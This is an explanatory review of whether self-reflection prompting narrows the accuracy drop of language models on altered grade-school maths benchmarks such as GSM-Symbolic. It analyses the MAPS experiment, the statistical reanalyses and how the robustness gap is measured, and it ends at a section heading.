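# Self-reflection prompting and the robustness of language models on altered reasoning problems

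## Altered problems, reflection rounds and what closing the gap would mean

Self-reflection prompting is a way to improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. A script prompts the model to critique its previous answer, then to write a new one using the critique. The method is often tried on school mathematics problems because each has one right answer and a computer can mark the responses.

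School mathematics is also where language models show a well-documented weakness. A model that does well on a familiar set of problems often does worse when someone alters them, for example by changing the numbers or adding an irrelevant sentence. A test made of altered problems is a *perturbed benchmark*, and the accuracy a model loses on the altered problems compared with the originals is its *robustness gap*. Reflection could help close this gap if the lost marks come from slips, since a second look should catch many of them, but if they come from misreading the problem, the second look may well repeat the misreading.

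### GSM8K and four ways to alter it

Most of the relevant experiments start from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) at OpenAI. Human writers composed the problems. Each takes between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. In a typical example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn a day? (16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, so $18.)

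GSM8K was hard for the largest models of 2021, but *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) describes the best models as approaching saturation on it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the best-known altered version of GSM8K, raises another problem with fixed public tests. Copies of the questions can end up in a model's training data, in which case a high score may partly reflect memorization.

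Altering the problems is the obvious check. Four kinds of alteration matter here. *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates three of them with Janet's ducks. The misspelling in the last row is a made-up example of the fourth.

| Kind of alteration | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | The ducks lay 20 eggs; Janet eats five, bakes with six and charges $3 | $27 |
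| Added steps | Janet also uses two eggs a day for a homemade hair mask | $14 |
| Irrelevant details | Janet feeds two eggs to her parrot, and a neighbour gives her two to replace them | $18 |
| Changed text format | "Janet's dcuks lay 16 eggs per day" | $18 |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem leaves the steps of the solution the same, so a model that really works through them should lose little accuracy. Golikov and colleagues object that a failure on new numbers may be only an arithmetic error, and that a failure on a more complex problem may show the limit of a model's ability rather than a lack of robustness. They instead scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rather than GSM8K, and left the mathematics unchanged. They reversed the order of the words, wrote the problem in a snaking line through a grid, or interleaved two problems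 word by word, and explained in the prompt how to undo the scrambling. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a milder change of format by adding typing errors to several benchmarks, including GSM8K. They replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard ("expkains") or swapped adjacent ones ("meltde").

The objection about difficulty is strongest for added steps. A longer problem gives anyone more chances to make a mistake, so we would expect difficulty alone to reduce accuracy somewhat, though it is hard to say by how much. Li and colleagues tested people with at least a bachelor's degree on their altered problems, which include added steps. The participants scored 98.75%, against 96.77% on the originals, so the altered problems were not noticeably harder for competent adults.

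### The reflection loop and who decides when to stop

Reflection builds on an older technique, chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, in which a model is asked to write out its steps before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique, using prompts that contained eight examples with written-out reasoning. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when the example in its prompt gives only an answer, but when the example includes the steps, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

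Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting more than doubled accuracy on GSM8K for the largest GPT and PaLM models tested. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored worse than they did without them. CoT has since become a standard prompting approach, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and it is the usual baseline for experiments on reflection.

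Reflection is supposed to repair a weakness in CoT. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and Cobbe and colleagues had already observed that it has no mechanism for going back, so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. Written steps give a reviewer something to check, but how many solutions it could correct depends on the kind of errors they contain. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong GSM8K solutions from LaMDA 137B, a Google model. In 46%, the reasoning was almost right, apart from something like a calculation error or one missing step. The other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence. A reviewer ought to catch a calculation error, but a misunderstanding is harder to catch, particularly when the model is reviewing its own solution.

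The loop itself runs as follows:

1. The model answers the question, normally with CoT.
2. The model gets the question and its own answer back and writes a critique. One of the prompts that Huang, Chen and colleagues used in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tells it to review the answer and "report any serious problems you find".
3. The model gets the question, the old answer and the critique, and answers again.
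4. A stopping rule either ends the process or sends the new answer back to step 2.

One self-reflection round consists of a critique and a new answer. Only the text in the prompt changes from round to round, while the model stays the same. The first answer takes one call to the model and each round adds two more, so one round brings the total to three calls and two rounds bring it to five.

Much of the disagreement about self-reflection is about step 4, the decision to stop. That decision can come from three sources.

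The signal to stop revising can come from the model itself. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), for instance, the model's critique can include a signal that no further work is needed. Huang and colleagues call the setting *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no outside information about whether its answer was right. The result then depends on how well the model judges its own work. It may stop too early at a wrong answer that looks fine, or revise a right answer that looks suspicious and make it worse.

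With a fixed number of rounds, the model can't choose when to stop, so every answer goes through, say, two rounds whether it needs them or not. The model may therefore change right answers as well as wrong ones, and the final accuracy depends on how many of each it changes. Researchers often combine the two rules by letting the model stop early but capping the number of rounds.

With an answer key, a program compares each answer with the known correct one and makes the model try again only if they differ. Right answers are never revised, so accuracy on a given set of problems cannot fall from one round to the next. Each retry also tells the model that its last answer was wrong, which a user normally could not do. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, class such set-ups as unrealistic for that reason, and Huang and colleagues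 add that somebody who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a model for it.

That criticism of the headline numbers seems right, but the experiments still show how often a model can find the right answer once it knows that it has failed. This is roughly the best that self-reflection could achieve if the model judged its own answers perfectly. Kamoi and colleagues find that correction works well on tasks with a reliable outside check, such as runnable computer code, but arithmetic word problems usually have no such check. This matters here because the largest set of figures on reflection and altered problems comes from the MAPS experiment in *Advancing Multi-Step Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models through Multi-Layered Self-Reflection* (de Souza Loureiro, Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues, 2025), which used an answer key and allowed at most three rounds of reflection.

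### General-purpose models and reasoning models

Reflection prompting is mainly of interest for *general-purpose models*, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which have not been specially trained to produce long reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, have had that training, usually through reinforcement learning that rewards results such as correct final answers. As a result, they reflect to some extent without being prompted. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents this change in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. Partway through training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while going back over its reasoning.

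Many recent models are hybrids of the two types. *HRBench* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5 among those with a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off. The switch can be made through the prompt template alone. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) explains that both modes use the same parameters, and that the template turns thinking off by supplying an empty reasoning section, so the model goes straight to its answer. Comparing general-purpose and reasoning models now often means comparing two settings of one model, and Zhu and colleagues could test GPT-5.4 with thinking on and off. The older experiments on reflection mostly compare separate models.

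### Two measures of the gap, and what would count as closing it

Write $A_o$ for a model's accuracy on the original problems and $A_a$ for its accuracy on the altered ones. The gap in percentage points is

$$A_o - A_a$$

and the gap as a share of original accuracy is

$$\frac{A_o - A_a}{A_o} = 1 - \frac{A_a}{A_o}.$$

Li and colleagues measure the drop as a share of a model's original accuracy, which they call the "performance drop rate". Measuring it in percentage points instead can reverse a conclusion. In their results, GPT-4 fell from 93.25% on GSM8K to 85.58% on the altered problems, and LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, fell from 13.42% to 8.12%. GPT-4 lost more percentage points (7.7 against 5.3), but LLaMA-2-7B lost a larger share of its original accuracy (39% against 8%).

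A model that solves 13% of the originals cannot lose more than 13 points, so measuring the loss in points makes weak models look better. Measuring it as a share of original accuracy avoids that, but when original accuracy is low, a handful of problems can change the share a lot. Either measure is acceptable, but mixing them causes trouble. De Souza Loureiro and colleagues define their "symbolic loss" as a plain subtraction, but the values they print are shares.

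Both measures also hide cases where a model solves the altered problem but fails the original. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved both problems in 81.54% of pairs. Subtracting this from the accuracies above shows that it solved only the original in about 11.7% of pairs and only the altered version in about 4.0%. The gap of 7.7 points is the difference between these. A gap of zero would therefore show only that alterations help a model about as often as they hurt it, not that they have no effect.

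Reflection also raises or lowers accuracy on the original problems, so the change in the gap, in points, is the gain on the originals minus the gain on the altered problems. The gap can therefore widen even when scores on the altered problems improve, as happened with CoT in the MAPS results. Llama 3.1-8B without any special prompt solved 76.1% of GSM8K problems and 60.4% of problems with one added clause. With CoT it solved 82.2% and 63.0%, so the gap grew from 15.7 points to 19.2 (or from 20.6% to 23.4% as a share of the original score). Each figure comes from five samples of 100 questions, so the widening could easily be chance, but the example shows why the calculation has to include the original score.

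Some measures leave out the change on the original problems. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, calculate how much of a gap an intervention recovers by dividing the gain on the altered problems by the gap before the intervention. This makes sense for their experiment, in which they repair the damage that typing errors do inside a model, because problems without typing errors have no such damage to repair. Applied to the Llama figures, the same formula would give a 17% recovery for CoT, even though the gap grew.

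The opposite problem arises when accuracy is near 100%. Suppose a model solves 97% of the original problems and 85% of the altered ones. Reflection can add at most 3 points to the first figure but up to 15 to the second, so almost any useful method will narrow the gap, even if it has nothing to do with robustness. GSM8K makes this worse because up to 2% of its problems contain errors serious enough to break them, according to an estimate by Cobbe and colleagues.

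The first question is whether reflection closes the gap, meaning that it helps more on altered problems than on originals, by more than the ceiling effect alone would produce, and without relying on an answer key. The second is which models gain most, and whether larger ones do, as they did with CoT in 2022. The answer may depend on whether gains are measured in points or in the share of errors removed. A model that goes from 60% to 80% gains more points than one that goes from 90% to 96%, but it removes a smaller share of its errors (50% versus 60%).

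## How GSM-Symbolic measures the gap, and how much of it is real

The MAPS experiment measured its robustness gaps on GSM-Symbolic, so how much accuracy reflection could recover depends on what that test measures. The main version changes only names and numbers. It lowers accuracy slightly, and for most models the drop is hard to distinguish from chance. Two harder versions, P1 and P2, produce much larger drops, but they also make the problems longer.

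### One problem, fifty versions

Mirzadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 14 balls. The template replaces the name and numbers with variables and specifies the allowed values for each. Conditions such as divisibility ensure that the answers are whole numbers. A program then fills in the template to create new versions of the problem. One version has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, which changes the answer to 90 balls but leaves the solution steps the same.

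GSM-Symbolic uses 50 versions of each template, or 5,000 questions in total. These form 50 test sets, each with one version of every problem. To catch faulty questions, the researchers read ten versions per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved.

GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models: 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight worked examples with written-out reasoning, followed by the question. The paper compared each model's average accuracy over the 50 sets with its accuracy on the 100 originals.

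Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals, usually by more than one standard deviation of the 50 scores. (Their table shows 22, but GPT-4o's lead is only 0.1 points.) Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Changing only the names left scores fairly close to those on the originals. Changing only the numbers lowered them more, and changing both lowered them most. The researchers suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also conclude, more ambitiously, that the models match problems to solutions they have seen before instead of reasoning.

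### P1 and P2 add steps

P1 adds one clause to each problem and P2 adds two. The paper's own example is about the price of a 60-minute telephone call:

- In the main version, the call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31.
- In P1, the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes. The answer is 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24.
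- In P2, there is also a 25% discount on bills over $10. The answer is 0.75 × 24 = $18.

The main version takes four operations, including the subtraction that gives the 50 remaining minutes. P1 takes seven, and P2 takes eight and also requires checking whether the bill is over $10. So we would expect lower scores on P2 even from a model that handles familiar and unfamiliar problems equally well.

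A crude way to estimate how much lower is to suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $q$, independently of the others. It then solves an $n$-step problem with probability $q^n$, so doubling the number of steps squares its accuracy. The last column below shows this calculation applied to the scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues report for the main version.

| Model | Originals (%) | Main (%) | P1 (%) | P2 (%) | P2 if steps double (%) |
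|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 67.4 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 85.9 |

Extra length alone could account for most of GPT-4o's drop and nearly all of o1-mini's. The three weaker models fall much further than the calculation predicts, and o1-preview doesn't fall at all. The doubling of steps comes from a single example, and the extra clauses may add fewer steps in other templates. The weaker models would then be even further below the prediction.

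Accuracy falls faster than the number of steps rises, which Mirzadeh and colleagues see as a sign of pattern matching. They may be right, but the added steps may also be harder than the old ones. Working out that 35 minutes fall under the third rate takes more care than multiplying 50 by 0.50, and applying the discount correctly requires getting the total right first. Arithmetic errors explain only part of the drop. When Gemma2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, wrote out its solutions, 98.3% of its equations were correct on the main version and 97.1% on P2. Over four and eight equations respectively, those error rates would lower accuracy by about 14 points, but it fell by 37.

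A drop on P1 or P2 therefore mixes fragility with difficulty, and the published scores don't allow us to separate the two.

### How much of the main drop could be chance

The main version keeps the number of steps the same, so the drop in accuracy on it looks like a cleaner measure of robustness. That drop is also much smaller, so chance is a serious alternative explanation.

A difference of one standard deviation is weak evidence. The 50 altered sets give a fairly precise estimate of a model's average, but its score on the originals comes from a single set of 100 questions. For a model that solves 80% of such questions, chance would typically shift that score by about 4 points if the questions were independent. All 25 models also answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to be slightly easier than the versions the templates produce, almost every model will do better on them, so the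 fact that 21 models did is much weaker evidence than it seems.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) reanalyzes the published scores. When the test allows for uncertainty in both scores, only three of the 25 models show a statistically significant drop, and one shows a significant gain. A gap is significant here if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. Pooling seven roughly independent models gives weak evidence of an overall drop.

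Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the originals as exact, and they accept that their results are not significant if that score is uncertain too. Their main reply is that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses, and someone who doesn't should fail it every time, so variation between versions already counts against the models. This seems reasonable for changed names, the case they discuss, but changing names hurt performance the least. For changed numbers, the argument would work only if models never made arithmetic mistakes.

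Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, went further and ran 20 of the open models again. Their analysis deals with a problem that simple averages hide. Fifty versions of the toy problem are not fifty independent tests, since a model that can't solve one of them will probably fail most of the others. They therefore fitted a mixed-effects regression to each model's answers:

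$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, and $V$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one. The term $u_t$ gives each template $t$ its own baseline to allow for differences in difficulty. The key coefficient, $\beta_1$, measures whether models do worse on altered versions than on the original from the same template. Its exponential is an odds ratio. A model with an 80% chance of solving a problem has odds of 4 to 1, and an odds ratio of 0.5 would cut those to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. The uncertainty estimate comes from resampling whole templates 2,000 times. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which is a rerun with newer models and mostly concerns irrelevant details, also resamples by template.

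Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. Twenty tests at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm even if there are no real drops, and after a standard correction for multiple testing, only phi-2's drop remained significant. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The other models may also have lost accuracy. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the altered questions, and the average drop was 5.3 points. The smallest statistically significant drop was 6.9 points, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop of 7.1 points was not significant. With 100 templates, this method therefore detects drops of about 7 points or more and misses most smaller ones. Small open models from 2023 and 2024 probably lost a few points on average, though phi-2 is the only clear individual case. Even the average is somewhat uncertain because the models were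 all tested on the same set of original questions.

The rerun also casts doubt on some of the published numbers. The new scores differ from the old ones by up to 22 points on the original questions and 27 on the altered ones. Długosz and colleagues suspect updated model files and small differences in the prompts. Another possible cause is duplicated results in the original table. Five base models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on GSM-Symbolic as their instruction-tuned versions, so one model's results were probably used for both. Gemma-7b, one of the models in these pairs, has the largest published drop, from 50.0% to 25.6%, but it lost only 0.3 points in the rerun. Llama3-8b, also in one of these pairs, gained 13.6 points in the published results but lost 7.6 in the rerun. Both are among the four models with a significant difference in the ICLR Blogposts analysis.

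### The altered problems contain larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers in their templates close to those in GSM8K, so that the test would measure reasoning rather than arithmetic. They didn't always succeed. For example, the toy template allows totals from 100 to 500, which excludes the original total of 62. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 86.6% of the time with numbers like those in the original, and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That difference of 4.5 points is not far from the model's full published drop of 5.9. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference is less than one point.

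Długosz and colleagues found a similar shift across the whole test. Comparing all the integers in the two sets of questions, they found a size below which the altered questions have a share of numbers 12 percentage points smaller. They then measured the load of each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its integers:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

The original toy problem has a load $\gamma$ of 5.1, and the version with 238 toys has a load of 7.4. Adding $\gamma$ to the regression shows whether larger numbers go with more mistakes, and whether models still do worse on altered questions at the same load. Larger numbers significantly reduced accuracy in four of the eight models. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, each extra unit of $\gamma$ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.77, so the change in the toy problem would reduce those odds by about 44%.

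| Model | Originals (%) | Altered (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, number size controlled | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
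| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

Długosz and colleagues conclude that number size accounts for half of the significant cases, which is a bit too strong. The odds ratio of Phi-3.5-mini moves a long way towards 1, which would mean no effect, but those of gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it hardly move. These two models were already close to the significance threshold, so a small change was enough to make their results non-significant. All eight odds ratios remain well below 1. Larger numbers seem to explain a good part of the drop in some models and almost none of it in others.

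### Models fail in different ways

To find out what else was going wrong, Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models four other prompt formats. One only changed the wording of the worked examples. Another set them out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The last two had the model write a short Python program, which a computer then ran, so the model no longer had to do the arithmetic.

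Code made the largest difference for phi-2. With the simpler of the two code formats, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the altered problems, so its 20-point drop disappeared. Długosz and colleagues conclude that its weakness is mainly arithmetic, but some of its errors were not arithmetic. In one problem, a man hires a car from 3 PM to 9 PM with one hour free, and pays $13 for the first paid hour and twice that for each later one. The answer is $117, but phi-2 doubled the price again every hour and continued past the fortieth hour.

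Gemma-2b's accuracy still dropped on altered problems after the rewording, but not when the problems had headings, perhaps because the headings helped the model match each number to its object. The drop disappeared mostly because accuracy on the original problems fell from 19.0% to 12.0%, while accuracy on the altered ones rose only from 12.0% to 14.5%.

In gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the drop appeared only with the original prompt format, and the size of the numbers made little difference. Długosz and colleagues take this as a sign of patterns learned from the training data. Llama-3-8B struggled with the new formats themselves. Its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded examples, and many of its answers were blank. As the paper acknowledges, these explanations are all guesses from the models' behaviour, without evidence from inside the models.

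On the version with 238 toys, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158 rather than the reverse, got −80 balls, and wrote that the problem statement contained an error. A useful critique needs to identify an impossible result and recheck the working behind it, but the model did only the first.

### What the re-evaluation leaves out

Długosz and colleagues tested only the main version, not P1, P2, or GSM-NoOp, which adds irrelevant details. Phi-3.5-mini lost 17 points on P1 and another 20 on P2. Chance is much less likely to explain drops that large, but greater difficulty still could.

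They also left out closed models and recent ones, and every model they ran has fewer than 30 billion parameters. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) partly address this in *GSM-SEM*, which compares accuracy on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic for 12 newer models in 14 settings, running each question at least five times. Accuracy was lower on GSM-Symbolic in every setting, by 2.4 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9 points, o3 lost 2.2 and Llama 3.1-405B lost 3.4. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.1 lost 2.2 points on its minimal reasoning setting and 5.2 on medium. Singh and colleagues report significance tests only for their own, more heavily rewritten problems, so we don't know how many of these small drops are real.

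### What a method would have to show

Reflection can only close a gap on the main version if one exists there. Most of the uncertainty about the gap comes from the original problems, which each model answered only once, so adding templates would help far more than generating new versions of the same 100. If a 7-point gap is detectable with 100 templates, a 5-point gap needs about 200 to reach significance and roughly 400 for a test to detect it four times out of five. The change in the gap after reflection needs its own margin of error, again with templates as the unit.

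A smaller gap also counts as an improvement only if the model solves more of the altered problems. Code met this condition for phi-2, which gained 27 points on the altered problems and 3 on the originals. The headings narrowed gemma-2b's gap mostly by lowering its score on the originals. Code is also a useful control for reflection. If it recovers as much of the lost accuracy as reflection does, reflection is probably just correcting arithmetic. That would be useful, but it wouldn't be evidence that reflection corrects a misreading of the problem.

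Results on P1 and P2 need to be compared with results on unaltered problems of the same length. Suppose reflection cuts a model's error rate per step from 5% to 3% on every kind of problem. Its accuracy rises from 81.5% to 88.5% on four-step problems and from 66.3% to 78.4% on eight-step ones. The gap between the two lengths shrinks from about 15 points to about 10, although the model is no more robust. Some GSM8K problems take as many as eight steps, so researchers could check whether a method raises accuracy more on P2 than on original problems of the same length.

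## The MAPS experiment: up to three rounds of self-written reflection prompts

MAPS is a reflection loop in which the model also writes the prompt for its own review. De Souza Loureiro and colleagues presented it at ECML PKDD 2025, a European machine learning conference, and tested eight general-purpose models on GSM8K and all three versions of GSM-Symbolic. Every model did better with MAPS than with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting alone on every version, but all of these gains relied on an answer key. Llama 3.1-8B made the largest gain, from 37.6% to 68.0% on P2.

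### How a round works

The loop has five steps:

1. The model answers the question with a CoT prompt.
2. A program compares the answer with the expected one and stops if they match.
3. If they differ, the model receives the question and a general reflection template, and rewrites the template to suit the problem.
4. The model follows the rewritten prompt, reflects on its mistake and answers again.
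5. The program checks the new answer. If it is still wrong, the loop returns to step 3, for at most three rounds in total.

Step 3 is the new part. In the paper's flowchart, writing the prompt, reflecting and answering again are separate steps. If each step takes one call to the model, a round takes three calls instead of the usual two, and a problem that goes through all three rounds takes ten, including the one for the first answer.

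Under the instructions for step 3, the model has to consider the type of problem, the mistakes people commonly make on it and how many steps it needs. The template has five parts, in which the model has to explain its error, list keywords for it, solve the problem again, write detailed instructions for solving it, and add general advice for similar problems. The model also has to invent a similar problem, with a wrong answer and the right one, as an example.

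De Souza Loureiro and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as tailored to the model's errors, but the instructions they print for writing those prompts have a slot only for the question, not for the failed attempt. Earlier answers appear later, in the reflection prompt, and the part of it that the paper prints lists them as numbers without the working. The prompts therefore seem to be tailored more to the problem than to the mistake.

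The paper follows Llama 3.1-8B through one P2 problem. Carlos has 720 almonds, 7 bowls and 3 tables. A bowl holds 24 almonds and a table holds three times as many. Two tables break, and Carlos eats a fifth of the almonds. The task is to find how many more bowls he needs for the rest. He has 576 almonds left. The remaining table holds 72 of them, and the other 504 fill 21 bowls, so he needs 14 more.

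The model first answered 7. It answered 7 again after one round of reflection, and 14 after the second. The paper attributes the correction to a prompt based on the earlier error analysis. That analysis may explain the correction, but the second prompt also listed both failed answers and told the model that its new one "MUST be different from your previous answers". The model could have abandoned 7 for that reason alone, without identifying its mistake.

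Most of the template's wording comes from *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024), in which nine models retried multiple-choice questions that they had answered wrongly. Those models saw the correct answer while reflecting, and a program then removed it from the reflection before the next attempt. The MAPS template still tells the model to solve the problem "based on your knowledge of the correct answer", but the model probably didn't see the answer. Nothing in the printed prompts supplies it, and two of the models tested with MAPS solved none of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, even after three rounds. They would surely have solved a few if they had seen the answers.

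### The design

De Souza Loureiro and colleagues sorted their models into three groups: smaller (Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and GPT-4o-mini), mid-sized (Gemma-2-27b and Mistral-Small-24b) and larger (Llama 3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o). Each model worked under five conditions:

- **Plain:** the question alone.
- **CoT:** eight worked examples, then the question and an instruction to think step by step.
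- **Fixed reflection:** the CoT answer, followed by one round with the same reflection prompt for every problem.
- **One-round MAPS:** the CoT answer, followed by at most one round with a self-written prompt.
- **Full MAPS:** the same, with up to three rounds. The paper labels this "MAPS 2–3L" and doesn't separate the second round from the third.

The temperature was 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next word each time, so repeating a run changes little. For GSM8K and each version of GSM-Symbolic, the score is the average over five random samples of 100 questions. With 500 questions, a score near 80% typically varies by about 2 points by chance, and by more on GSM-Symbolic, where many questions share a template.

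The experiment doesn't test the fixed prompt over three rounds. Full MAPS differs from fixed reflection in both who writes the prompt and how many attempts the model gets, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters.

The original and altered problems also don't match, because the GSM8K questions are random samples, while all the GSM-Symbolic questions derive from the same 100 problems. This probably matters little for strong models. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the full GSM8K test set and 95.0% on those 100 problems. For weaker models the difference can reach several points.

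The mean of five whole-number scores out of 100 has to be a multiple of 0.2 points, but 12 of the 160 averages for GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic are not, including the 76.1% and 95.5% for Llama 3.1-8B on GSM8K. These 12 presumably come from a different number of questions. Eleven of them are GSM8K scores, which every gap depends on.

### Did fixed reflection use the answer key too?

The paper describes the procedure only as adding a fixed prompt to the model's output, which suggests that the model reviewed every answer. If so, fixed reflection would be a test of intrinsic self-correction, with rather encouraging results.

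Other evidence, however, suggests that the models reflected only on wrong answers. The flowchart for fixed reflection has a correctness check before the reflection prompt. The prompt tells the model that it answered incorrectly, which would make little sense after a right answer. Renze and Guven, whose method this condition copies, retried only the wrong answers. In 48 comparisons with CoT, covering eight models and six test sets, fixed reflection raised accuracy in 39, left it unchanged in nine and never lowered it. If the models had also reviewed their right answers, they would probably have changed some of them to wrong ones, and at least a few scores should have fallen.

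So the fixed-prompt condition very likely used the answer key, but confirming this would require checking the authors' code.

### Accuracy on the original and altered problems

| Model | GSM8K, CoT (%) | GSM8K, full MAPS (%) | P2, CoT (%) | P2, full MAPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82.2 | 95.5 | 37.6 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 85.6 | 94.6 | 51.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.9 | 97.5 | 70.8 | 87.6 |
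| Mistral-Small-24b | 97.0 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 95.0 | 98.6 | 78.4 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 94.8 | 98.4 | 79.2 | 92.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.3 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 98.4 |

Compared with CoT, full MAPS narrowed the P2 gap for all eight models. Averaging over the models gives a picture of all five conditions:

| Condition | GSM8K (%) | Main (%) | P1 (%) | P2 (%) |
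|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.7 | 80.2 | 74.9 | 67.5 |
| CoT | 92.5 | 87.3 | 84.3 | 71.4 |
| Fixed reflection | 95.4 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 81.5 |
| One-round MAPS | 95.7 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| Full MAPS | 97.3 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 88.6 |
| Share of CoT errors that full MAPS removed | 64 | 58 | 62 | 60 |

The average gap between GSM8K and P2 fell from 21.1 points with CoT to 8.7 with full MAPS, but the last row suggests that this was not a large gain in robustness. Full MAPS removed about 60% of the errors on every test, altered or not. The gap shrank mainly because of the ceiling effect, since the models had made about four times as many errors on P2 as on GSM8K.

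Four of the eight models removed a larger share of their errors on P2 than on GSM8K, and the other four did the reverse. The GSM8K figures are also shaky, since Mistral-Small-24b made only about 15 errors there in 500 questions, and some of those problems may be faulty. Still, these numbers give little evidence that reflection helps more on altered problems.

GPT-4o scored half a point higher on P2 than on GSM8K after full MAPS. De Souza Loureiro and colleagues present this as a sign that larger models can overcome the gap entirely, but half a point is two or three questions in 500, and GPT-4o had a gap of only 2.8 points to begin with.

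The CoT scores are sensitive to the set-up. Mirzadeh and colleagues also used eight worked examples, but their P2 score for Gemma-2-27b was 63.4%, compared with 78.4% in the MAPS paper. The two papers' scores for GPT-4o-mini are close (72.4% and 70.8%). The 15-point difference for Gemma-2-27b is as large as the gain MAPS gave the same model, so some unreported detail of the prompt, sampling or hosting may affect the score as much as three rounds of reflection.

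### How the paper measures the loss

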